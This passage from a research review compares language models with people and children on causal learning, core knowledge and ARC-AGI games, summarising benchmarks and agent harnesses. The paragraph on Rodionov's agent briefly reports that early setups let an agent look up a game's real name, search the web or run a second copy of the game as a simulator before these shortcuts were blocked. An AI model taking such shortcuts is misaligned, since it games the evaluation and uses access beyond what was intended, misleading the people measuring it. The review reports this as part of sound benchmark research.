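Every model, like the adults, did worse when the machine needed both objects than when either was enough. This points to a shared expectation, or at least a shared habit of testing one object at a time, because the two rules are mirror images. A machine that needs any one of its nexioms lights up for a group of objects exactly when a machine that needs all of them stays dark for the remaining objects. A learner with no preference between the rules, who tested large groups as readily as small ones, would therefore find them equally hard. Samiei and colleagues instead attribute the difficulty to the rule that requires both objects, which they say takes more evidence to identify.

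People and models agree less on other causal judgments. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) compares more than 20 models with people on 11 tasks in which two causes can produce the same effect. For example, if either of two switches can light a lamp and the lamp is on, learning that one switch is on makes it less likely that the other is on, because the first already explains the light. People lowered their estimate too little, an error that most of the models did not share. People seemed to allow for causes that the task had not mentioned, while most models followed the stated rules more closely. Allowing for unmentioned causes makes people less accurate on these tasks, but it is sensible in an unfamiliar game, where the screen may not show everything that matters.

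Models and people also differ in what they expect of whole games. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) collected judgments of how fair 121 new games were. Models that did not reason before answering gave judgments more like one another's than like people's. Reasoning models came closer to people's average judgment, but for some games none captured the spread of human answers. The researchers also had trouble getting GPT-5 to answer like a novice.

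### Exploring the same worlds

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* examines more closely how people and models experiment. Participants first explored a small grid world with no goal or reward. They then had to fill in a hidden part of the screen, notice when a rule changed, or reach a target arrangement.

People spent about an eighth of their actions restarting the world and another eighth waiting to see what would happen. No model spent more than 7% on the two combined, and Claude 4 Sonnet never restarted in 31 of the 43 worlds. After restarting, people also tended to replay much of what they had just done. The overlap between their actions before and after a restart was 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.19 to 0.36 for the models. This fits the researchers' view that people restart to test ideas, since replaying a sequence with one change is a controlled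 experiment, but the researchers did not test that view directly. Some models noticed during the test that what they saw contradicted a rule they had learned, and they used the rule anyway.

This comparison somewhat favours people, because the "human" score for each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had one attempt. The models also date from 2025. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 20 text games with strange hidden rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch earns the player a promotion and hard work doesn't. Between 21 and 30 students played each game, and players had five or ten attempts. The table gives average scores, where higher is better.

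| Player | Best attempt | Average over all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| Best five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 |

The people in the first row are the best of more than 20 in each game, so they are not typical players. Even the best five students scored below both models, so the average student must have too.

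The styles of play differed more than the scores. The action sequences of the three best students had an average similarity of 0.54 from one attempt to the next, compared with 0.66 for the agents. After a worse attempt, those students set a new personal best on the next one 33% of the time, and the agents 22% of the time. Part of that gap may arise because the students were chosen for their highest scores, which favours people who recovered well. The best students did better than Opus 5.5 in games that rewarded finding a new strategy, while Opus 5.5 did better in games that needed long sequences of steps or exact calculation.

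Some evidence suggests a closer match. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 people with eight reasoning models on games written in the same language as EMPA's. Both the people and the models saw only coloured objects. The paper measured how far each learner's distribution of steps to a first win was from the human distribution, where 0 means identical. The closest model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, scored 0.28, while EMPA scored 0.49 and a standard deep reinforcement-learning agent scored 3.07.

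The models took about as long as people to win, which is weak evidence that they share people's expectations. The measure presumably leaves out levels that a model never won, and people won 75% of levels while the best model won 65%. The models' prompts also included a general description of grid games. After a first win, people needed a median of 32 steps to win the same level again, and the models needed 45 to 88. Some models repeated their winning route exactly, including detours, even after describing a shorter one, though this mostly disappeared in the larger models.

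Botos and colleagues also compared the models with brain scans of the players. The models' internal activity predicted the scans about ten times better than the activity of networks trained on the games, although the correlations reached only about 0.1. The researchers recorded the models' activity as they read the state of the game, before they had reasoned or planned. The result is therefore better evidence of how people and models represent a scene than of which rules they expect.

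People also differ a lot from one another. In *Language and Experience* (2025), the median person solved nine of ten new games, and a model that builds explicit theories solved all ten. In one game that required trying combinations of objects, a quarter of the players tested the combinations systematically and were about as efficient as the model, while 40% largely failed. A model could match the average player in that game without resembling either group.

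### How long a wrong rule survives

A strong prior speeds up learning when it is right. In *Do You Get the Hint?* (2025), people and models played Concept, a board game about guessing an idea from clues. The models needed fewer guesses when both found the answer, but people found more answers overall. When the answer was harder to find, the models often kept pursuing a wrong idea, while people went back and reinterpreted the clues. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) describes the same problem in the ARC-AGI-3 games, where a model that misreads a game at the start can reinforce the misreading with each action.

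Bayes' rule suggests that observations should easily correct this. Under an exact check, a single contrary observation eliminates a rule, however probable it was. Even ROTE, which allows for occasional slips, lowers a rule's relative weight by a factor of 45 for each wrong prediction, so six contrary observations outweigh odds of a billion to one in the rule's favor. Wrong rules survive because the agent either never makes the observation that would contradict them or has no better rule to replace them with.

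Summaries can cause the first problem. In a *Learn2Play Bench* game about combining ingredients into gems, one agent tried a combination that failed, then added a rule to its own instructions to avoid many others, including one that would have worked.

### Keeping several rules in play

GX-Chen and colleagues dealt with the missing alternatives by having the model write down many hypotheses before it began. They discarded duplicates, gave the rest equal weight, and told the model to choose actions that would eliminate as many as possible. In a version with eight objects, the models did as well on machines that needed several blickets as on the others when they had enough hypotheses.

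The right rule still has to be on the list, so drawing more hypotheses helps only if the model sometimes writes that rule. Equal weights also discard useful knowledge. In the room with the key, teapot, shoe and lamp, an agent that weighted all four equally would be as likely to try the teapot first as the key.

*Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes an agent that keeps the weights. It maintains a pool of candidate models, updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule, and runs the experiment whose result should be most informative. In the two-lever example, pulling both levers again would teach it nothing, because every rule predicts that the door will open. If all the candidates fit badly, the agent asks the language model for new ones. It also keeps a variety of candidates even when one looks almost certain.

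Multiple drafts help only if the agent compares them on the right cases. Pinductor, Six and colleagues' agent, compares its drafts only on recorded data, which could not expose the wrap-around error in Block. Comparing the drafts on an untried action would have revealed it.

*Twin* (2026) reports how often one agent ran deliberate tests, or probes, while playing 25 unfamiliar games. The agent planned in a program that modelled each game, and at the first wrong prediction it abandoned its plan and repaired the program. Probes made up 7.1% of its 11,562 actions, and 95% of them were meant to separate competing ideas about how the game worked. The share of probes was 19.1% on first levels and 5.3% on second levels. These figures don't show how much worse the agent would have played without the probes.

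The best controlled evidence comes from Courtis and colleagues, whose agent completed far fewer ARC-AGI-3 games without its estimate of uncertainty. The agent also keeps ideas in plain English when it can't yet express them as code, which improved its early learning compared with keeping only a program.

Another precaution is to keep the original observations, so that a wrong conclusion about an early step does not become permanent. WorldCoder does this with a replay buffer. Li and colleagues compared six ways for an agent to carry experience between attempts in *Learn2Play Bench*. With Kimi K3, the complete record of earlier play worked at least as well as any method that summarised it, but with Claude Opus 5, two of the summarising methods scored higher than the complete record.

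## Do language models have core knowledge?

Most of the comparisons with people so far involve adults and rules that anyone could work out with enough attempts. Core knowledge, the small set of systems that Spelke thinks infants start with, is a stricter standard for a human-like prior. A test of it can measure three different abilities. Take the principle that objects persist when hidden:

- Stating: the model says that a ball still exists after someone covers it with a cup.
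- Applying: the model reads that the ball is under the left cup and that someone swaps the left and middle cups, and answers that the ball is now under the middle one.
- Perceiving: the model watches a video of the cups and can tell where the ball is.

A language model's ability to state a principle of core knowledge is weak evidence that it has that knowledge, because models have trained on textbooks that state the principle. Core knowledge theory is about perception, since infants can neither state a principle nor read a description. An agent that writes programs mostly needs to apply principles, because its designers usually give it a list of objects and it doesn't have to perceive them. A model could therefore lack core knowledge in Spelke's sense and still write a good transition function. But a model that can state a principle may still fail to apply it. In Bai and Xiong's task with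 two rooms, most of the programs let the agent walk through the wall.

### Twelve abilities, from Piaget

The broadest test of perception is CoreCognition, which has 1,503 questions about images and videos. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 230 models that accept images as well as text. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are out of date. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for people, for GPT-4o and for o1, which had the highest average of the models the paper lists individually. It groups the abilities by the stage at which the psychologist Jean Piaget thought children acquire them.

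| Ability | Stage | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries between objects | Early | 86 | 87 | 79 |
| Continuity | Early | 79 | 63 | 64 |
| Permanence | Early | 88 | 53 | 57 |
| Spatial layout | Early | 76 | 68 | 61 |
| Constancy despite changes in appearance | Early | 91 | 81 | 88 |
| Intuitive physics | Middle | 92 | 59 | 75 |
| Seeing from another's viewpoint | Middle | 92 | 43 | 55 |
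| Conservation of quantity | Middle | 89 | 70 | 78 |
| Categories within categories | Middle | 72 | 58 | 75 |
| Understanding intentions | Late | 82 | 85 | 88 |
| Mechanical reasoning | Late | 88 | 78 | 85 |
| Tool use | Late | 92 | 97 | 98 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models do well on abilities that children acquire late and badly on those they acquire early. That holds for these two models, but seven of the 30 models in the paper's table have nearly the opposite profile, scoring 55% to 83% on taking another's viewpoint and 24% to 35% on intentions.

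Larger models did better on the late abilities. Size helped significantly less on seven of the nine early and middle abilities, and larger models did worse at taking another's viewpoint. The open models had at most 110 billion parameters, so this trend may not extend to the largest models of 2026.

The researchers also changed 45 of the questions to reverse the correct answer while keeping the wording the same. One pair concerns a bridge that appears to narrow with distance. A model that understands the concept should get both versions right, but almost none did equally well on the two. Some of the largest models, including GPT-4o, did well on the familiar version and worse than chance on the altered one, which suggests they relied on what such pictures usually show.

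CoreCognition describes core knowledge as innate, which is closer to Spelke's view than to Piaget's, but it takes its list of abilities from Piaget, who thought that children construct them through experience. Boundaries, continuity and permanence correspond to Spelke's object system, and spatial layout partly corresponds to her geometry system. Tool use and mechanical reasoning fit neither system, and CoreCognition has no separate test of number. Piaget's framework puts understanding intentions last, while Spelke reports that three-month-olds already expect people to act efficiently. By Spelke's standard, the models' good scores on intentions might count partly as a success.

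Adults also got about a fifth of the continuity questions wrong. Adults should rarely miss questions that test only what infants can do, so these questions probably require other skills too.

### Permanence or tracking?

In one type of permanence question, a video shows someone hiding a ball under a cup and then shuffling the cups. To answer, a model must expect the ball to keep existing while hidden and also follow every swap.

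Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, separated these two requirements using videos of identical cups. When nobody moved the cups, most models answered almost perfectly. With a single swap their accuracy dropped sharply, and with five swaps every model tested scored no better than chance. The videos without swaps are a weak test of permanence, because a model can pass by reporting where it last saw the ball. But the errors suggest that permanence was not the difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro reasoned correctly that the ball moves with its cup, but misjudged which cups had moved.

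Newer models do better if they can write out their reasoning. In *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested them in November 2026 on videos of cups and on still images that each show one swap. With three cups, guessing is right 33% of the time.

| Model | 5 swaps, video | 10 swaps, images | 16 swaps, video | 50 swaps, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
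| Claude Opus 5, direct answer | 32 | 36.4 | 42 | 32 |
| GPT-6 Sol, direct answer | 30 | 34 | 32 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 96 | 97.6 | 34 | 40 |
| GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning | 84 | 99 | 78 | 97 |
| RecurrentVLM, direct answer | 100 | 99.6 | 91 | 99 |

RecurrentVLM is a small model that Ye and colleagues built and trained on these games. Its attention layers, the parts of the network that use earlier input, also receive their own previous output, so the model can carry the ball's position forward as the video plays. Without this change, the same model with the same training scored 37% on 16 swaps and 38% on 50. Ye and colleagues examined the layers of both versions. In the ordinary one, the ball's position became readable one attention layer deeper for about every two swaps, and the layers ran out after about ten swaps.

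On this evidence, the models fail at long shell games mainly because they cannot update a position many times without writing it down, not because they expect the ball to vanish. Their ability to track the ball still differs from human core knowledge, which Spelke describes as automatic. GPT-6 Sol needs about 600 tokens of written reasoning to follow five swaps.

The difference matters much less to an agent that writes programs. A program keeps the ball's position in a variable, which persists when a cup covers the ball, and one line of code updates it after each swap. Fifty swaps are then no harder than five, as long as something else correctly identifies which cups moved.

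### Seeing or knowing?

These tests may all measure eyesight rather than core knowledge, because models see poorly in some ways. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collected 388 simple visual puzzles, such as following a line through a tangle or finding two identical figures. Adults scored 94.1%. The best model at the time, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, about 20 points behind six-year-olds. A model that cannot follow a line could fail a test that uses pictures even if it knows about objects.

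*MET-Bench* (Cohen and Mooney, 2025) gave models the same problem in text and in images. The problem was a shell game of ten swaps, with each swap shown as either a short phrase such as "1 swap 3" or a picture. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, it was right 98.2% of the time with text and 36.6% with pictures, even though it identified the swap in every picture. When it turned the pictures into text before solving the game, its accuracy returned to 98.2%. So GPT-4o could identify the swaps and track the ball separately, but could not do both at once. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 later closed this gap on ten swaps.

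A more realistic test in the same paper still showed a large gap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to choose which of four scenes from the game Minecraft would follow an action. It scored 88.4% when the scenes were described in text and 41.8% when they were shown as screenshots. Random guessing would score 25%. The text listed facts that the model had to work out from the screenshots, so some of the gap does come from visual perception.

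Other comparisons support this. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that every model it tested did worse on mathematics problems shown as images than on the same problems as text. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) compared the internal components models use for equivalent text and image tasks, such as counting words in a list and counting objects in a picture. On average, the two versions of a task shared only 18% of these components.

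Ballout, Jassim and Bruni (2025), in *Pixels to Principles*, asked models whether short videos were physically possible, for instance whether a ball could hang in mid-air. People were right about 80% of the time, and no model scored above 54%. A simple classifier trained on the output of the models' vision components could often tell possible videos from impossible ones, so that output contained the information and the language component did not use it. On a harder set of videos, *IntPhys 2*, neither component contained this information. The researchers showed the models only one frame per second, which may have hidden some of the impossible events.

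The objection is therefore partly right. Models can apply much of this knowledge to words, which helps agents that receive their surroundings as text. But core knowledge is for interpreting what one sees, so a model's failure to use it that way counts against the claim that its prior is human-like.

The clearest case of models stating a principle without perceiving it is conservation, the understanding that pouring water into a taller glass does not change how much there is. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, made 192 videos in which a quantity stays the same and 192 matching ones in which it changes. Six people answered correctly 98% of the time, while the 112 models ranged from about 20% to 69%. Models that did better on the first set tended to do worse on the second, because they mostly answered "the same" whether or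 not the quantity changed. The researchers report that nearly three-quarters of the models got both videos of a pair right less than 10% of the time, when guessing would give 11%.

When blank images replaced the video, 62 of the models still answered "the same" most of the time. They had learned the principle from text and repeated it without checking whether anyone had added water. Putting a definition of conservation in the prompt did not help. The strongest models tested were from 2025. Because conservation is a skill of later childhood, this result is more informative about the gap between what models learn from text and what they can see than about the core knowledge systems of infants.

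### Models beside children

If a model's prior developed as a child's does, weaker models might make the same mistakes as younger children. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six tasks from a standard set for children: arithmetic, vocabulary, understanding sentences, reasoning about other people's beliefs, completing visual patterns and mentally rotating shapes. It compared the answers of 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany with those of 19 open models and three commercial ones, including GPT 5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash.

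Larger models matched children more closely on which tasks were hard, though not as closely as two halves of the children matched each other. The models did well on vocabulary and arithmetic, but all of them were close to chance on mental rotation. Within a task, models and children agreed only weakly on which questions were hard. Relative to other questions, addition was easier for children than for the models, and fractions were harder. Children found flat shapes easier to rotate than solid ones, while the models found solid shapes easier. In the arithmetic task, the models had the most trouble counting objects in a picture.

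On arithmetic, sentences and beliefs, the smallest models' wrong answers best matched those of lower-ability children, who were often younger, and larger models' answers best matched those of higher-ability children. On vocabulary and visual patterns, most models matched all ability groups about equally well.

The match with younger children may partly reflect how it was measured rather than a similarity in development. Tan and colleagues compare the share of children who chose each answer with the share of the model's runs that did, using a score that is 0 when the shares are identical and rises as they differ. Suppose 60% of a group of children choose the right one of two answers. A model that guesses at random scores 0.02, almost a perfect match, while a model that is always right scores about 10, because the formula heavily penalises a model that never gives an answer some children give.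 A weak model can therefore resemble young children on this score by guessing.

These tasks show that a model's strengths can come in a very different order from a child's. They don't test core knowledge directly, since the youngest children tested were five.

### Does this count against innateness?

Nativists hold that people are born with some knowledge, or with mechanisms specialised for learning it, while empiricists hold that general learning from experience is enough. A language model starts with no knowledge of objects, so if it learns from text that they persist, an empiricist might conclude that babies need not be born with that knowledge either.

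Most of this debate has been about grammar. In his argument from the poverty of the stimulus, Noam Chomsky claimed that children hear too little language to settle which grammatical rules are right, yet all arrive at the same ones, so they must start with constraints on what a grammar can be. In 2023 the psychologist Steven Piantadosi replied that language models learn grammar without such constraints. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) separates two claims: that no learner could acquire grammar from data without innate knowledge, and that children do not acquire it that way from the data they actually get. Language models seriously challenge the first claim, but they provide little evidence about the second because they train on far more language than children encounter.

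Language models train on far more language than a child hears. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), a reply to Piantadosi, points out that models train on trillions of sentences. A child who heard one sentence every five seconds for twelve hours a day would need over 300,000 years to hear a trillion.

Core knowledge raises a further problem that more modest training would not remove. The people who wrote the text and code already saw the world as made of lasting, solid objects. They refer to the same cup from one clause to the next, and in their programs they give each object its own variable. If a model recovers the idea of an object from this material, that shows that people's writing preserves the idea, but not that a learner could form it from raw experience, as an infant without innate knowledge would have to.

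Video is a better test of the empiricist view than text, because a recording of a rolling ball doesn't include a person's description of how balls roll. Results from V-JEPA, which was trained on ordinary videos, are therefore stronger evidence than anything a language model does.

Language models' failures do not support nativism either. Luo, Li and Deng (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child*, list three possible reasons for them: models lack built-in faculties, they have the knowledge but cannot retrieve it, or they meet basic and abstract ideas all at once instead of in the order a child would. Only the first would favour nativism. The second has some support from CoreCognition, where describing the relevant concept in the prompt raised accuracy by more than 6%. Luo, Li and Deng think suitable data could fix the problem, and propose training models on simulated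 versions of infant experiments. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) has since released 1.5 million such samples for models that generate video.

Ye and colleagues' results suggest that data may not be enough, because training on shell games alone did not teach an ordinary network to play long ones. Changing the network's structure helped. The new structure is built in, as nativists would expect, but it is a general way of carrying information forward in time and contains nothing about cups or balls. A fair test of what babies need would require a model that learns from roughly what a baby sees and hears. Tan and colleagues wanted to include models trained on children's own experience in their comparison, but had no suitable ones.

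## Can these agents learn games that assume only core knowledge?

Most of the games so far reward both general knowledge and specific knowledge, such as that keys open doors. The ARC benchmarks, a series of puzzles and games from the ARC Prize Foundation, come closest to isolating general knowledge. Their designers try to make tasks that a person can solve using only core knowledge.

### Puzzles that need no outside knowledge

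François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first set in 2019 with a paper called *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Chollet argued that nobody can compare people and machines fairly without stating what both may know beforehand, and listed four kinds of prior based on core knowledge theory:

- Objects: things hold together, continue to exist, and affect one another by contact.
- Goals: some things act with a purpose.
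- Number: a solver can count and compare small quantities.
- Geometry and topology: a solver can recognise lines, symmetries and rotations, and tell inside from outside.

Each puzzle in this set, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of grids with up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver applies the rule to a new grid. For example, a rule might fill every closed outline with yellow. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but harder rules. People need about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

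Such a rule is a short program, so early solvers searched for programs. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written building blocks, much as EMPA searched a human-designed language. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a 2026 solver of this kind that has no neural network and uses hand-written detectors for core-knowledge patterns to guide the search. It scored 13.33% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle.

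In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) had a language model write and test the programs, and scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard of the 2026 competition. This score and the one for hand-written detectors come from different puzzles. Frieder also trained the model further and does not attribute the result to any single component. Still, the gap suggests that a language model proposes better programs than hand-written detectors do.

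Test-time training, in which a network trains briefly on each puzzle's own examples, also works as an alternative to writing programs. The best entry of 2024 used it to reach 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1. The 2025 winner used it to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a winning score of 91.25% a year later.

By then, high scores on these puzzles were weak evidence of general knowledge. The puzzles' data represents each colour as a number. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours, but in its reasoning the model correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The foundation concluded that the model had trained on plenty of ARC data. A developer can also generate millions of similar puzzles and train on them, which removes most of the novelty even if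 the test puzzles stay secret.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, consists of games instead of puzzles. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and has up to seven actions: five keys, an undo key, and clicking on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. Players get no instructions, stated goal or list of objects, so an agent has to supply its own prior about objects, the one that mattered most to Dubey and colleagues' players.

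The designers allow objects, geometry, basic physics and things that pursue goals. They rule out letters, numerals, pictures of real things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". The locked door could therefore appear only in abstract form, perhaps as a white bar that vanishes after the player touches a blue square.

The paper cites Spelke and Kinzler for its list of priors, but the list is looser than their theory. It includes momentum, which young infants do not seem to expect of hidden objects. The test players were also adults, who know that games have levels and that arrow keys usually move something. "Core knowledge" here means roughly what any adult knows without special training.

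The designers checked that two games were different enough by considering whether one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. They also required that random play win a level at most once in 10,000 attempts, with some leniency for the easy first level.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. So although the foundation states that people can solve 100% of the games, a typical person might not finish them all.

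### A scoring example

The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with a human baseline. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the one in the middle, or just below the middle if the number is even. With four or five finishers, that is the third. An agent's score for the level is

(human actions / agent's actions)²

Later levels count for more, with weights of 1, 2, 3 and so on. Suppose a game has five levels and an agent plays it as follows:

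| Level | Human baseline | Agent | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The agent's score is 4 / 15, or 27%. If it had matched the baseline on the first four levels, it would have scored 10 / 15, or 67%. An agent can earn a little extra on a level by beating the baseline, but its score for a game can't exceed 100%.

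The measure counts only actions in the game. An agent can think for hours, or try thousands of moves inside its own program, without lowering its score. The measure therefore captures sample efficiency, which is what the claim about prior knowledge concerns, but it is a poor guide to effort. One of the best runs, described below, cost nearly $19,000 for the 55 games in the test set, or about $340 a game. People's attempts lasted a median of 7.4 minutes.

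### From 0.5% to 100%

The foundation divides its games into 25 public ones, which are easier, and two hidden sets of 55 each. It uses one hidden set, called semi-private, to test companies' models, and keeps the other for its competition. At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any model on the semi-private games, 0.5%. An agent that finished only the first level of each game, as fast as people do, would have scored several percent.

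Scores since then depend heavily on the harness, the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and manages its memory. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* separates scores from two kinds of harness. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The table gives verified scores on hidden games.

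| Model | Tested in 2026 | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize, and the figure for Opus 5 comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Faisal gives the scores for the last three models, except Fable 5.2's 97.7%, which comes from ARC Prize's results page. That page doesn't list the harness, but its other figures match the adapter scores.

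The adapter adds no knowledge of the games. Under the Standard harness, a model loses its reasoning after every move and has to reconstruct it from its notes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the higher scores to keeping the reasoning and condensing old context. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one setup for every company so that comparisons are fair. That is reasonable for ranking models, but the adapter scores are more informative about what a model knows about unfamiliar games, because a person playing the same game remembers what they were just thinking.

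Smaller open models do worse. In the 2026 competition, where entries ran offline on limited hardware, the winner scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. Frieder's entry scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. It kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts for each game.

### Agents built for these games

Other developers wrote their own harnesses and mostly tested them on the 25 public games. Several of the resulting agents write a program that models the game, as WorldCoder does, but without WorldCoder's list of objects.

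In Arcgentica, from the company Symbolica, one language model plans without interacting with the game. It delegates to other models, which explore the game, test ideas about it and report back in short summaries, so that the planner's memory doesn't fill up with screens. Arcgentica solved all three games that the foundation had released before the launch.

OPINE-World, an agent by Courtis and colleagues that forms its own object types, also separates acting from writing the program. It accepts a program only if the program reproduces every recorded change to the objects. A program could pass this check while ignoring parts of the screen that the agent never counted as objects.

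*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, which separates the same two problems. The agent first decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter, then writes the rules as a program and plans inside it. Schema scored 98.98% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. However, it used a stronger model to replay any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which can only raise the average.

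NVIDIA (2026) reports that its AVO system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. The 30% is the official score on the hidden games, and the 100% is the score on the easier public games, so the comparison overstates how much the system helped.

Sergey Rodionov's first agent wrote an executable model of the game, simplified it at intervals, checked it against everything recorded so far and used it to carry out plans. In early versions of the setup, an agent could find out the game's real name, search the web, or start a second copy of the game and use it as a simulator. Rodionov blocked these shortcuts and then tried to determine which parts of the design were responsible for the agent's success.

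### What happens without the program

Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compares four versions of a simpler agent. All four run on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with files, a command line and Python. Each version adds something to the one before:

- Textual: the agent keeps a written description of how the game works.
- Executable: it must also maintain a program that simulates the game, and a planner.
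- Simplification: between turns it also gets prompts to replace special cases with shared rules.
- Verification: it also gets templates for the program and tools that replay every recorded attempt. The program's predicted screen must match the recorded one in all 4,096 cells.

The ARC Prize Foundation's analysis of 160 attempts had found that models sometimes noticed what an action did without working out the general rule, or finished a level without learning anything they could use on the next. This gave some reason to expect the program to help, since writing the rules as code could force an agent to state them in general form.

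Rodionov ran each version on the 25 public games with two language models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at two levels of reasoning effort. The table gives average scores.

| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
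| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

On its own, requiring a program lowered the score in three of the four rows, and by 1.8 points on average over all four. Simplification then added 4.0 points on average, and verification another 4.5. The quality of the model mattered far more than how it had to record its knowledge, since going from the weakest model setting to the strongest added 38 points, averaged over the versions.

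The verification version came first in every row. If the four versions were equally good, that would happen about once in 256 times, so the advantage is probably real. But it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many price-weighted tokens as the textual version. Verification also came with ready-made templates and was never tested without simplification, so the study doesn't show which of these helped.

Each version played each game only once per setting, so luck could account for many of the smaller differences. With GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, the verification version scored 4.76 on one game where the textual version scored 90.56. A score of 90 on that game would have raised the verification version's average by 3.4 points, which is more than its lead over either the textual or the simplification version at that setting. In another run, which Rodionov discarded after a computer restarted, the agent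 spent 1,008 actions on a first level that takes people 61. That level would earn 0.4% under the scoring formula.

A follow-up used GPT-5.6 Sol and an improved harness, with the textual and verification versions only:

| Version and effort | Score | Unsolved levels, of 183 | Actions | Weighted tokens, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual, extra high | 92.3 | 5 | | 32 |
| Verification, extra high | 99.0 | 0 | 8,347 | 91 |
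| Textual, maximum | 96.0 | 0 | 10,111 | 31 |
| Verification, maximum | 98.8 | 0 | 7,758 | 103 |

At maximum effort, an agent that only had to describe the game in words finished every level, using 41% fewer actions overall than the human baselines, which total 17,135. Rodionov concludes that the answer to the question in the paper's title is no, at least for that model on the public games.

The result counts against a strong claim for program world models, that an agent needs a lasting, runnable model of its surroundings to use what it knows. It doesn't show that code is unnecessary. The textual agent didn't have to maintain a program, but it could write and run a short script at any time, and the paper does not report how often it did.

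The official tests come closer to removing code, since the foundation gives models no tools, though a company's model might use hidden ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on these tests. ARC Prize reports that the model wrote the mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand it invented to track the state and plan its moves. This looks a lot like a program world model that the language model runs in its reasoning instead of on a computer. If so, stating the rules explicitly may be the useful part, and a strong enough model may not need a computer to apply them without mistakes. Running the program should still help with weaker models or with games that need long calculations. The exact check, which needs a program to check, was also the only addition that helped at every setting.

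### Whose knowledge is it?

Harnesses can contain much human knowledge even when they include nothing specific to a particular game. Schema directs the model to look for objects and their properties, and objects come first on Chollet's list. Rodionov's templates assume that a game has a hidden state, that actions change it by fixed rules, and that the screen is a picture of it. The simplification prompts add a preference for general rules. People presumably bring all of this to a new game without being given it. An agent that succeeds with such help shows that it can apply these ideas, but not that it would have thought of them on its own.

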